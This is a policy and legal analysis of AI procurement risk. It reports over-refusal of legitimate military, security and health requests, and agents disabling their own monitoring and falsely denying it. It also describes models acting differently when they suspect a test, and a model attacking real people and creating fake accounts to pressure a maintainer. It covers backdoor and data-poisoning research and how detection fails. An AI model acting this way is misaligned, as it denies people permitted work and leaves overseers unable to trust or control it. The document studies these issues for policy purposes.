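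Dependence on future versions mostly gives the provider bargaining power. It resembles the British worry that Huawei might be unable to maintain its equipment. It matters less if the buyer can switch quickly. An agency that can move its work to another model in a fortnight has little to fear from an unwelcome upgrade. But if its contractors have built a single model into hundreds of products, the agency may have to accept the provider's next version, even if the provider has no access to the agency's machines.

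Holding the weights does not remove this dependence, since the publisher of an open-weight model can stop releasing new versions. The buyer is less dependent if it also has the right to modify the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* discusses the Department's strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights it needs to modify and upgrade military AI systems without the original contractor. With the weights and those rights, an agency could retrain an old model for new tasks. Matching the provider's next model would take far more computing power and expertise, which few agencies have.

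## Can hidden behaviour in a model be detected or ruled out?

Testers can sometimes detect hidden behaviour in a model, but nobody can yet rule it out, even with access to the weights. This makes integrity a hard criterion to apply. When Britain doubted Huawei's equipment, inspectors could read the source code, although they could rarely confirm that the program running in the network came from it. No source code specifies a model's behaviour, so an agency has to rely on tests and on what researchers can learn from the weights.

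A provider can plant hidden behaviour in a model, an outsider or a disloyal employee can plant it without the provider's knowledge, or it can emerge from training without anyone intending it. Suppose Larkfield's tool leaves cracked turbine blades out of its summaries, but only for one type of aircraft. The danger to the crew is the same whatever the cause, but officials who want to exclude the provider need to know the cause, because sections 3252 and 4713 both define the risk by what someone may do.

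### How little poisoned text it takes

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and activated by a particular input, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the research back to image classifiers in 2019. Researchers later used words, writing styles and sentence structures as triggers, and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) studied backdoors that make a model write exploitable code.

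Providers gather much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider might plant a backdoor by publishing the right documents, an attack called poisoning. Earlier work assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, which is impractical for a big model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attacker needs a nearly constant number of documents, so the share hardly matters. The team came from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

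Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. If the attack worked, the finished model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

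The team chose to study gibberish output, which is a nuisance rather than a form of espionage, because they could measure it during training. They also gave an existing model of 8 billion weights further training with a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

The figure of 250 may not hold for the models agencies buy. The leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion weights, and their providers can filter the training text and keep training the model afterwards. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The backdoor faded at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they had too few cases to explain why.

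Still, the attack seems to take few resources, and it does not need the provider's cooperation. A provider's honesty therefore protects its customers only partly, as with Kaspersky, though here the danger comes from strangers on the web rather than from a government with legal power over the company. Every provider that trains on web text is exposed, so the risk gives an agency no reason to prefer one to another unless some demonstrably filter that text better.

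### Searching the weights for a backdoor

An agency that downloads an open-weight model can search it for hidden behaviour before using it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a search works on about 800 backdoored models they had built, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They assumed a searcher in roughly an agency's position, who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to fear, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

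Three of the four search methods adjust a prompt step by step to push the model towards the misbehaviour. These three repeatedly found general-purpose jailbreaks but never a planted trigger.

The fourth method tries a long list of candidate triggers and ranks them by how often each sets off the misbehaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens (words or fragments of words). A real searcher would have to guess it. Testing every candidate on about 150 prompts takes some 3.6 million answers per model. The same tokens make 576 million pairs and about 8 × 10²¹ five-token phrases, so nobody can try every phrase an attacker might have picked. The experiment shows that a strong backdoor is easy to recognise once someone tries its trigger, but this is little help if the trigger is a phrase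 nobody would think of.

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase. In one set of *ToxScreen* models, the trigger was a subject, and the model wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. The researchers trained another set on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and then used the name Joe Biden as the trigger, although it never appeared in the training data. A buyer worried about political triggers would have to test topics as well as words. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises existing detection methods because most of them assume that the trigger is explicit and narrow. One existing method repeatedly retrains the model on clean data and measures how its weights drift, but it misses backdoors added after the initial training.

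Other researchers examine a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes two small models that continue English text in French or German when a trigger is present. Some internal features fired reliably whenever the trigger was present, so they made good detectors. But switching those features off rarely stopped the behaviour. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, whereas an agency would not.

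Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied a similar backdoor by looking at "attention heads", the components that carry information between words. They compared the ten heads most involved in recognising the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language in normal use. Depending on the model, the overlap they report works out at between three and six heads, so the backdoor partly used components that the model already relied on for ordinary work. The researchers hope that defenders can exploit this overlap, but for now it means that an inspector cannot simply look for a part that does not belong.

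Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably detects every backdoor. They did find that some of their poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning sign. An agency should treat that sign with care, because weak safety training can have the same effect.

### When the model suspects a test

An agency without the weights depends mostly on acceptance testing, which means trying the model on sample tasks before approving it. A tester who runs 10,000 prompts without a failure can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than three in 10,000 prompts of that kind. The test provides almost no evidence about other kinds of prompts, such as those that contain a trigger.

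It also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model reliably acts as its makers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

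A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so how often the suspicion affects what it does is more informative than how often it arises. Anthropic tried to measure this by having an investigator review audit transcripts with tools for reading the model's internal states. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent of those for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A buyer needs that information to decide how far to discount a good test result.

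There is some evidence from outside the company. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. If the effect holds more widely, an agency that tests a model in an obvious test environment will underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

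A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In an incident at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people, and when researchers later recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence, rather than dismiss it as play-acting, even when the model seems to think nobody is real.

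None of these models had a known backdoor or had been trained to deceive a procurement office. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and recognise a test might appear harmless during the evaluation and behave differently afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should therefore depend less on tests before deployment and more on monitoring the model in use.

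In the Anthropic case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department of War had not explained why its own testing would fail to catch hidden biases. In March 2026, the Department could reasonably have answered that tests can miss a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered, and research on test awareness has since strengthened that answer. But the Department did not give it at the time, and a court reviewing an exclusion looks mainly at the reasons officials had when they decided.

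### The provider's own security

Someone who breaks into a provider, or already works there, could do more damage than someone who publishes poisoned web pages. Two events in 2026 show this concern is realistic, though neither is known to have involved tampering with a model.

Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

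On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

To plant a backdoor in a model, an intruder who can read salary records would still need permission to change the training data, the training process or the finished weights, and a well-run company keeps those systems separate from payroll. A thief who only copies the weights can tamper with the copy, which matters to a buyer who gets a model from an unfamiliar source. The break-in does show that a company with leading AI models can still be exposed through a supplier's software.

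Hidden behaviour planted by an intruder or disloyal employee is the easiest kind to fit into the legal definitions. Secretly altering a model is sabotage, and "any person" in section 4713 plainly covers both. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and a foreign intelligence service would obviously qualify. Either statute can apply even if the provider is entirely innocent. Officials would have to show that this provider's defences leave a real opening for such tampering, and that exclusion is necessary even though the provider might be able to close it.

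### Misbehaviour nobody intended

In the July incident, UK AISI asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately left internet access on, and that the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

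*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but results were similar for other providers' models. The news site Forkast reports that in the original tests, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

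Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 such cases of its own by mid-October 2026. A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

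An agency would have good reason to worry about a model like this, because an agent that attacks a contractor's software does the same damage whether or not anyone at the provider wanted it to. But such conduct is hard to fit within the statutory definitions of a supply chain risk. "Person" in federal law ordinarily covers individuals and organisations, not software, so the model is probably not "any person" under section 4713. The provider is a person, but it did not sabotage anything, and it did not "maliciously" introduce a function if it was trying to train the behaviour out.

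Officials could try two other routes. The first is to argue that an adversary could exploit the flaw. If a model readily obeys instructions hidden in a document, a hostile state can use that weakness to manipulate the agency's system, and it doesn't matter that the weakness was accidental. The history of section 3252 gives this reading some support. The district court quotes a 2010 Senate report about the danger that someone could exploit military systems through malicious code "and other defects introduced by suppliers". But every model has exploitable weaknesses, as does nearly all other software, so officials would need to show that one provider's model was markedly worse, which they can do by testing. This argument would not cover a model that misbehaves with no attacker involved.

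The other route depends on what the provider knew. Suppose a provider's tests show that its model sometimes corrupts files, and the provider hides the results and sells the model to an agency anyway. A court might well see that as manipulating the product's integrity, especially if it reads "manipulate" broadly. Bad faith is much harder to infer if the provider publishes the results. A rule that treated published incidents as grounds for exclusion would give providers a strong reason to stop publishing them, and agencies would lose one of their few sources of information about hidden behaviour.

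The D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether hidden behaviour can be detected or ruled out, because it was considering restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude on purpose. Some of its language could apply more widely. The majority relied on the Department's uncertainty about "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended", and a buyer can have that doubt about any unreliable product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain. If later courts read the phrase on its own, ordinary unreliability could become a ground for exclusion, and the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" would do little to limit the definition.

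An agency can better deal with a merely unreliable model by rejecting the bid or ending the contract, since neither step requires a finding about anyone's intentions.

### The black box argument

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May 2026, the judges repeatedly raised the difficulty of knowing what is inside a model. Bloomberg reported that Judge Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box." Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The government's lawyer said the software could contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes the panel pressing both sides on whether this opacity justified the designation.

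The research supports the government's argument. If a buyer cannot verify a product by inspecting it, as it can with other equipment, it has to rely on the supplier's word and competence. An agency that has lost trust in the supplier then has little other basis for accepting the product. On this view, the Department needed a good reason to doubt the people who would train the next version of Claude, but it did not need to find a backdoor.

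Anthropic's supporters can reply that every provider sells a black box, and the government has conceded that Claude is no riskier than the others. The district court made a similar point about older technology, observing that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update if they wanted to. Opacity makes misplaced trust more harmful, but it doesn't show which suppliers can be trusted.

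The assessment then depends on the evidence about the particular provider. Within weeks of the designation, Under Secretary Michael had stopped warning of remote interference and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government said it feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" model. As evidence, it cited Anthropic's hostile public statements and an executive's questions about a military operation. The district court could not see how these led to sabotage. Judge Henderson, who later dissented in the D.C. Circuit, said at the hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness".

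The government's strongest argument is that a company forced to drop a restriction from its contract has a motive to build the same restriction into the model, where the buyer may not find it. That is possible, and research on backdoors suggests that a determined provider could probably hide one. But Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, announced its refusal, and repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. A company planning to secretly sabotage the Department's systems would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

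## How can a buyer establish where a model's weights come from?

An agency needs to know who trained a model before it can judge them, and at present it mostly has to take the supplier's word. Documents can make the supplier's account more precise, and tests can sometimes show that it is false, but no tool available to an ordinary buyer can reconstruct a model's whole history from its weights.

Weight provenance is the documented origin of a model's weights: who trained them, from which earlier model, and who has altered them since.

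### How a model acquires a lineage

Base training, which starts from random weights, is so expensive that many companies take weights that someone else has published and change them.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as aircraft maintenance reports. It changes the original weights θ to θ + Δ, where Δ is usually small. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, often by rounding each weight to fewer digits. Merging combines models that have the same structure, most simply by taking a weighted average, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, so a merged model can derive from models developed in two countries.

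In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, without needing to transfer any weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama models that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. These versions had weights derived from American models but got much of their behaviour from a Chinese one.

Chinese developers also learn from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from these models. If a rule traced a model's origin through the other models whose answers its developer had used, many Chinese models would therefore have partly American origins.

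### An American product on a Chinese base

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a tool for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor did not disclose in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found this out within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic and reading the model's identifier. A company that wanted to hide the base model could have changed the identifier.

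Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), one of its vice presidents said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained the Kimi weights further on a large dataset of code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful work, in a simulation of its coding tool. Cursor published this method and reused it for Composer 2.5, but did not disclose the additional training data.

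Cursor started its training from Kimi's weights. The figure of a quarter measures only computing effort, so nobody can tell from it which of Kimi's behaviours remain in Cursor's model.

Suppose a reseller sells Composer 2 to a software office in the Department of War. The reseller deals only with Cursor, an American company. Checking who owns Cursor won't tell the reseller that Moonshot supplied the model's base, because a company can supply a base without owning shares in the company that uses it.

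### How far the defence ban reaches

The sale would probably not breach section 1532, the AI ban in the defence authorisation act for 2026. AGORA reproduces the text, which defines covered AI as "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer, or companies that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports. Moonshot does not appear to be one of these companies. VentureBeat lists its backers as Alibaba, Tencent and the investment firm HongShan.

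Section 1532 is narrower than the general ban on AI from China and three other hostile countries described in WilmerHale's summary and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. For models from developers outside the DeepSeek family, it only required the Secretary to consider issuing guidance to exclude those he determines pose a national security risk. Contractors must stop using those models only if he issues that guidance.

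Moonshot could be a target of such guidance because it is based in China. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, could be too because it is on the government's list of Chinese military companies. A court order in July 2026 suspended one effect of that listing, which concerns lobbyists, but the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), tells contracting officers to apply the listing for all other purposes.

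Even with guidance against Moonshot, officials would have to show that Moonshot "developed" Composer 2. Cursor could reply that it developed the model itself, and the Department could reply that both companies did, one after the other. The statute does not specify how much of the work a company must do to count as the developer. Congress was clearer earlier, when it banned anything Kaspersky provided "in whole or in part" and, under section 889, products that use Huawei equipment as a "substantial or essential component". A court might infer from the absence of such words that Congress left derivatives out on purpose. But a contractor could then avoid the ban with a few hours of fine-tuning, so a court might be reluctant to read the law that way.

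The word "successor" doesn't clearly settle this. It most naturally means DeepSeek's next model, since the definition covers a successor only if DeepSeek or its family developed it.

The table applies the most natural reading to an American company that starts with a DeepSeek model. A court could disagree, especially about heavy retraining and merging.

| What the American company does | What passes to the result | Is the result still "developed by" DeepSeek? |
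|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy under a new name | Everything | Yes |
| Compresses it | Nearly everything | Almost certainly |
| Fine-tunes it lightly | The weights, slightly changed | Probably |
| Retrains it heavily, as Cursor did with Kimi | The starting point and an unknown share of the behaviour | Arguable |
| Merges it with an American model | A share of the weights | Arguable |
| Trains an American model on its answers | Some behaviour, but no weights | Probably not |

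The ban covers DeepSeek's own versions of Llama because DeepSeek developed them. An American contractor that trained Llama on R1's answers in the same way might end up with a very similar model that the ban does not cover. If the concern is a slant or flaw in R1's answers, the contractor's model could be just as affected.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* shows that the intelligence agencies' ban on DeepSeek relies on the term "covered application", which suits a chatbot app better than weights inside another company's product. The general procurement rules do not deal with a model's lineage either. The model text of FAR Part 40 published by the Department of Energy (2026) lists specific procedures for FASCSA orders, telecoms equipment, Sudan and Iran, but none for AI models. A FASCSA order could be more exact than these bans, because the officials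 drafting it could name the derivatives they want to exclude.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration has tried to address a model's origin directly in a clause for its own contracts. Its first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required AI "developed and produced in the United States" and prohibited any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* read this as covering open-source model components from abroad. On that reading, Composer 2 would have been ruled out by its Kimi base. But Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the draft did not explain when an AI system counts as developed and produced in the United States.

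The June draft was more flexible. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that contractors had to "maximize use" of models that met several criteria. An American company had to develop and run the model, and its core could not come from a developer under a hostile government's influence. Incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control. Cursor could have called Kimi an open-source component, but would have struggled to call it incidental because it was the base of Cursor's model.

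The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause treats models differently according to how much their developers publish. A prime contractor need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down the supply chain for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. This exception does not cover "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights without the training code and data. The distinction makes sense because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made and could in principle repeat the training.

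But the developer of an open-weight model has little reason to sign an American contractor's terms. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the June draft's obligations for such developers unworkable. The final clause partly avoids the problem. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a company counts as a subcontractor only if it supplies something for the contract and handles government data. If Cursor ran its model on its own servers, Moonshot would handle no government data and so would not count as a subcontractor. The prime contractor would still be responsible for compliance, but it would have no signed statement from the company that did the base training.

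Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued during the consultation that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is a sensible way to protect an agency's prompts, but it does not help an agency worried about what someone trained into the weights.

The clause also applies only when the government is buying AI. If Larkfield's programmers used Composer 2 only to write the code for their summarising tool, the clause would not cover that use unless the contracting officer extended it. Section 1532, by contrast, applies even if the contractor never delivers the model.

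### What signatures and ingredient lists prove

To sign a model, a publisher runs its files through a hash function, which produces a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters a single weight. The publisher then signs that number with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows the files have not changed since the holder of the key signed them, which protects a buyer against a corrupted download or a copy that a thief has tampered with.

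A valid signature is not evidence of how the model was trained. Cursor could have signed Composer 2 on launch day without mentioning Kimi, and the signature would still have been valid.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's ingredients. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models and let a supplier record a model's parent, training datasets and file hashes. If every contractor supplied a bill of materials, an agency could, within minutes, find all its products built on Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

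However, the supplier fills in the list, and a buyer cannot tell from it what the supplier left out. A list for Composer 2 that began with Cursor's own training would have looked complete. Government advice has the same limit. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners advised organisations to track where their training data came from and protect it with digital signatures. An organisation can do this for its own work, but if it downloads Kimi, it cannot create the records of Moonshot's training.

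Training records are the best evidence of how a model was made. They include logs, lists of training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An inspector with enough computing power could rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next. Records that pass this test would be much harder to fake than a signed statement. But Cursor's records would begin with its download of Moonshot's weights, and Moonshot keeps the records of the training before that.

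### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fingerprinting examines a model for signs that it was derived from another. Someone who has both models' weights can compare them, since models trained separately from random starting weights do not normally have closely matching weights. A dishonest supplier can make this harder by reordering a model's internal parts, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. Buyers of a hosted service usually can't make the comparison because they don't have the weights.

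*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated "control" models. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester concludes that it is a derivative. Suppose the suspect matched Kimi, the supposed parent, on 52 per cent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 44 per cent. A gap that large, about 3.6 standard errors, would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

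The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models. Of the models it identified as derivatives, 90 to 95 per cent were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derivatives. It missed at least one in ten, so a negative result does not prove that a supplier's model is not a derivative.

A positive result is also weaker evidence when derivatives are rare. A hypothetical test might catch 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flag 7 per cent of unrelated models. About 92 per cent of its flags would be correct if half the models an agency checks were derivatives, but only about 39 per cent if one in twenty were. An agency that screens all its suppliers should therefore not treat a flag as proof, but as a reason to ask the supplier questions.

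The method works only if fine-tuning leaves most of the parent model's behaviour in place. Heavy retraining makes this less likely, and about three quarters of the computing power used to train Cursor's Composer 2 went into training done on top of the base model. The models in the experiment were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2.5. Error rates could be considerably higher for a model like Composer 2.

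A model distilled from Kimi, meaning one trained to imitate its answers, may also agree with Kimi unusually often, even if it contains none of Kimi's weights. The test could then detect a real connection without showing whether it comes from shared weights or from distillation, and under section 1532 that difference may decide whether the ban applies.

### What a contractor can honestly certify

The reseller of Composer 2 could truthfully certify which version it is delivering, give the file hashes if it has the files, and name the base model that Cursor has disclosed. The reseller could also describe the checks it made and say that it knows of no other parent model. Cursor could go further and certify what it did to the weights after downloading them. Neither could certify from its own knowledge how Moonshot trained Kimi.

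Even a company that trained its own model from scratch would take a risk by certifying that the model contains "no Chinese AI". The public web now includes answers generated by DeepSeek and Qwen, and the company may not know how many of them ended up in its training data. It could more safely certify that it did not start from another developer's weights and did not deliberately train on a named model's answers.

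Freshfields advises that the definition of covered AI requires due diligence on a model's origins and ownership. Under the General Services Administration's clause, a contractor uses signed statements from subcontractors and a record of its own checks to show compliance, and must report a material violation within 72 hours. Officials may not check much beyond this. For the telecoms bans, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War lets contracting officers rely on a bidder's statement unless they have an independent reason to question it. If officials treat models the same way, a false statement about a base model could go unnoticed until someone outside the government discovers it, as happened with Composer 2.

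A contractor that knowingly gives a false certificate to get paid can be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor cannot protect itself by refusing to ask where the weights came from. A reseller that relied in good faith on Cursor's account before the news came out would have a reasonable defence, but a reseller that certified a purely American origin a month after the news would not.

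The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. If an agency learns about the Chinese base model and keeps paying, the contractor has a strong argument that the origin did not matter. Agencies therefore have a reason to state in the contract which ancestor models they will not accept, and to act when they find one.

Employees who know that a certificate is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which matters because they may be the only people who know which weights the company started from. The Justice Department already pursues contractors over cybersecurity, and Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) describes a recent settlement. A contractor could also lose the contract or face debarment. If the government terminates an order for cause, the General Services Administration's clause caps what the contractor owes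 for decommissioning the model at 25 per cent of that order, but the cap does not limit damages for fraud.

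## Is a model that refuses lawful requests a security risk?

A model may refuse lawful requests even when the agency knows exactly where it came from. Britain's worries about Huawei's reliability as a supplier concerned spare parts and maintenance, but a model can fail its user by declining a request while the service is running and the licence is paid. In the middle of an operation, that could do as much harm as a broken radio. Whether such a refusal should count as a supply chain risk depends mainly on whether the provider hid the restriction from the buyer, although the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 leaves little room for that distinction.

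### Why refusals are hard to predict

A refusal can come from the model's training, from a separate filter, or from the company that built a product on the model. That company usually attaches standing instructions to every request. Larkfield's instructions might limit its summarising tool to aircraft maintenance, and the model would then refuse to tell a mechanic how to treat a fuel burn. The provider would have had no part in that refusal, so an agency has to find the source of a refusal before it blames anyone.

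Instructions are the easiest to check because someone wrote them down. Filters are often small models themselves, but an engineer can at least see which one blocked a request. Trained refusals are much harder to predict. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. The model then generalizes from these examples to new requests, sometimes because of a superficial resemblance, like the one between Larkfield's ejection-seat report and a question about bombs. Many services also pick each word partly at random, so a model may answer a borderline request once and refuse it the next time.

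A contract term is more predictable than a model's refusals. A lawyer can read it before the parties sign, it forbids the same conduct every day, and the parties can negotiate an exception.

Even a low refusal rate matters when a model works through a long task alone. If it refuses each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per step, a 50-step task has about a 60 per cent chance of finishing without a refusal.

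### How often models refuse legitimate work

The highest published refusal rates are for military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions a soldier might legitimately ask, written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The most cautious model refused 98.2 per cent of the questions outright. Models also gave evasive answers to up to 21.3 per cent. The research comes from EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if general ones look unsuitable.

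Network defenders have a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 examples from a competition in which American students protect computer networks against attack. Models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests to help harden a system and 34.3 per cent of requests to help analyse malicious software. They refused more often when users said they were authorised to do the work, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. An official would naturally respond to a refusal by explaining who is asking and why, which could make another refusal more likely.

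*Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) tested 30 models on about 32,000 harmless health questions that touch on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. The more cautious models refused up to 80 per cent of the hardest questions.

*FORTRESS* (2025), Scale AI's test set on national security and public safety, shows that a buyer who chooses a model that rarely refuses may get one that also answers dangerous requests. Experts wrote 500 dangerous requests and paired each with a harmless version. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.8 for refusing harmless requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06. Their risk scores on the dangerous requests were about 14, 66 and 78, so a buyer who judged suppliers only by willingness to answer would have rated DeepSeek the safest of the three despite its having the highest risk score.

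All four test sets consist of requests that look dangerous, so their refusal rates greatly overstate how often a model would refuse ordinary office work. Several of the models are also out of date, and none of the four works gives a rate for Claude Gov, the version that the Department of War used. The rates vary enormously between models and between wordings, so an agency can't infer how a model will treat the agency's requests from the provider's general reputation for caution.

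### The incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The US District Court for the Northern District of California does not describe the prompts in its ruling. Claude probably refused them because public health officials ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help anyone make biological weapons.

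Anthropic told the court that once it learned of the problem, it "worked promptly" with the government and outside partners so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. In an email during its contract negotiations with the Department, some time between December 2025 and early March 2026, the company called the issue "almost resolved". The ruling gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the fix took.

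Under Secretary Michael described the incident in two declarations he wrote after the designation, and the government cited it repeatedly in its briefs. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reported the July hearing as it happened. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, cited the CDC's trouble as an example of how the risk might arise. Judge Rita Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions. Harlow answered that the agency had still tried to use Claude for a permitted purpose and a guardrail had stopped it. The Department feared the same thing could happen where the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake.

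The judge wrote that nothing in the record indicated that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limitations "maliciously or even negligently", or that it was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the issue. The D.C. Circuit gave refusals more weight. Its majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", presumably including the CDC incident.

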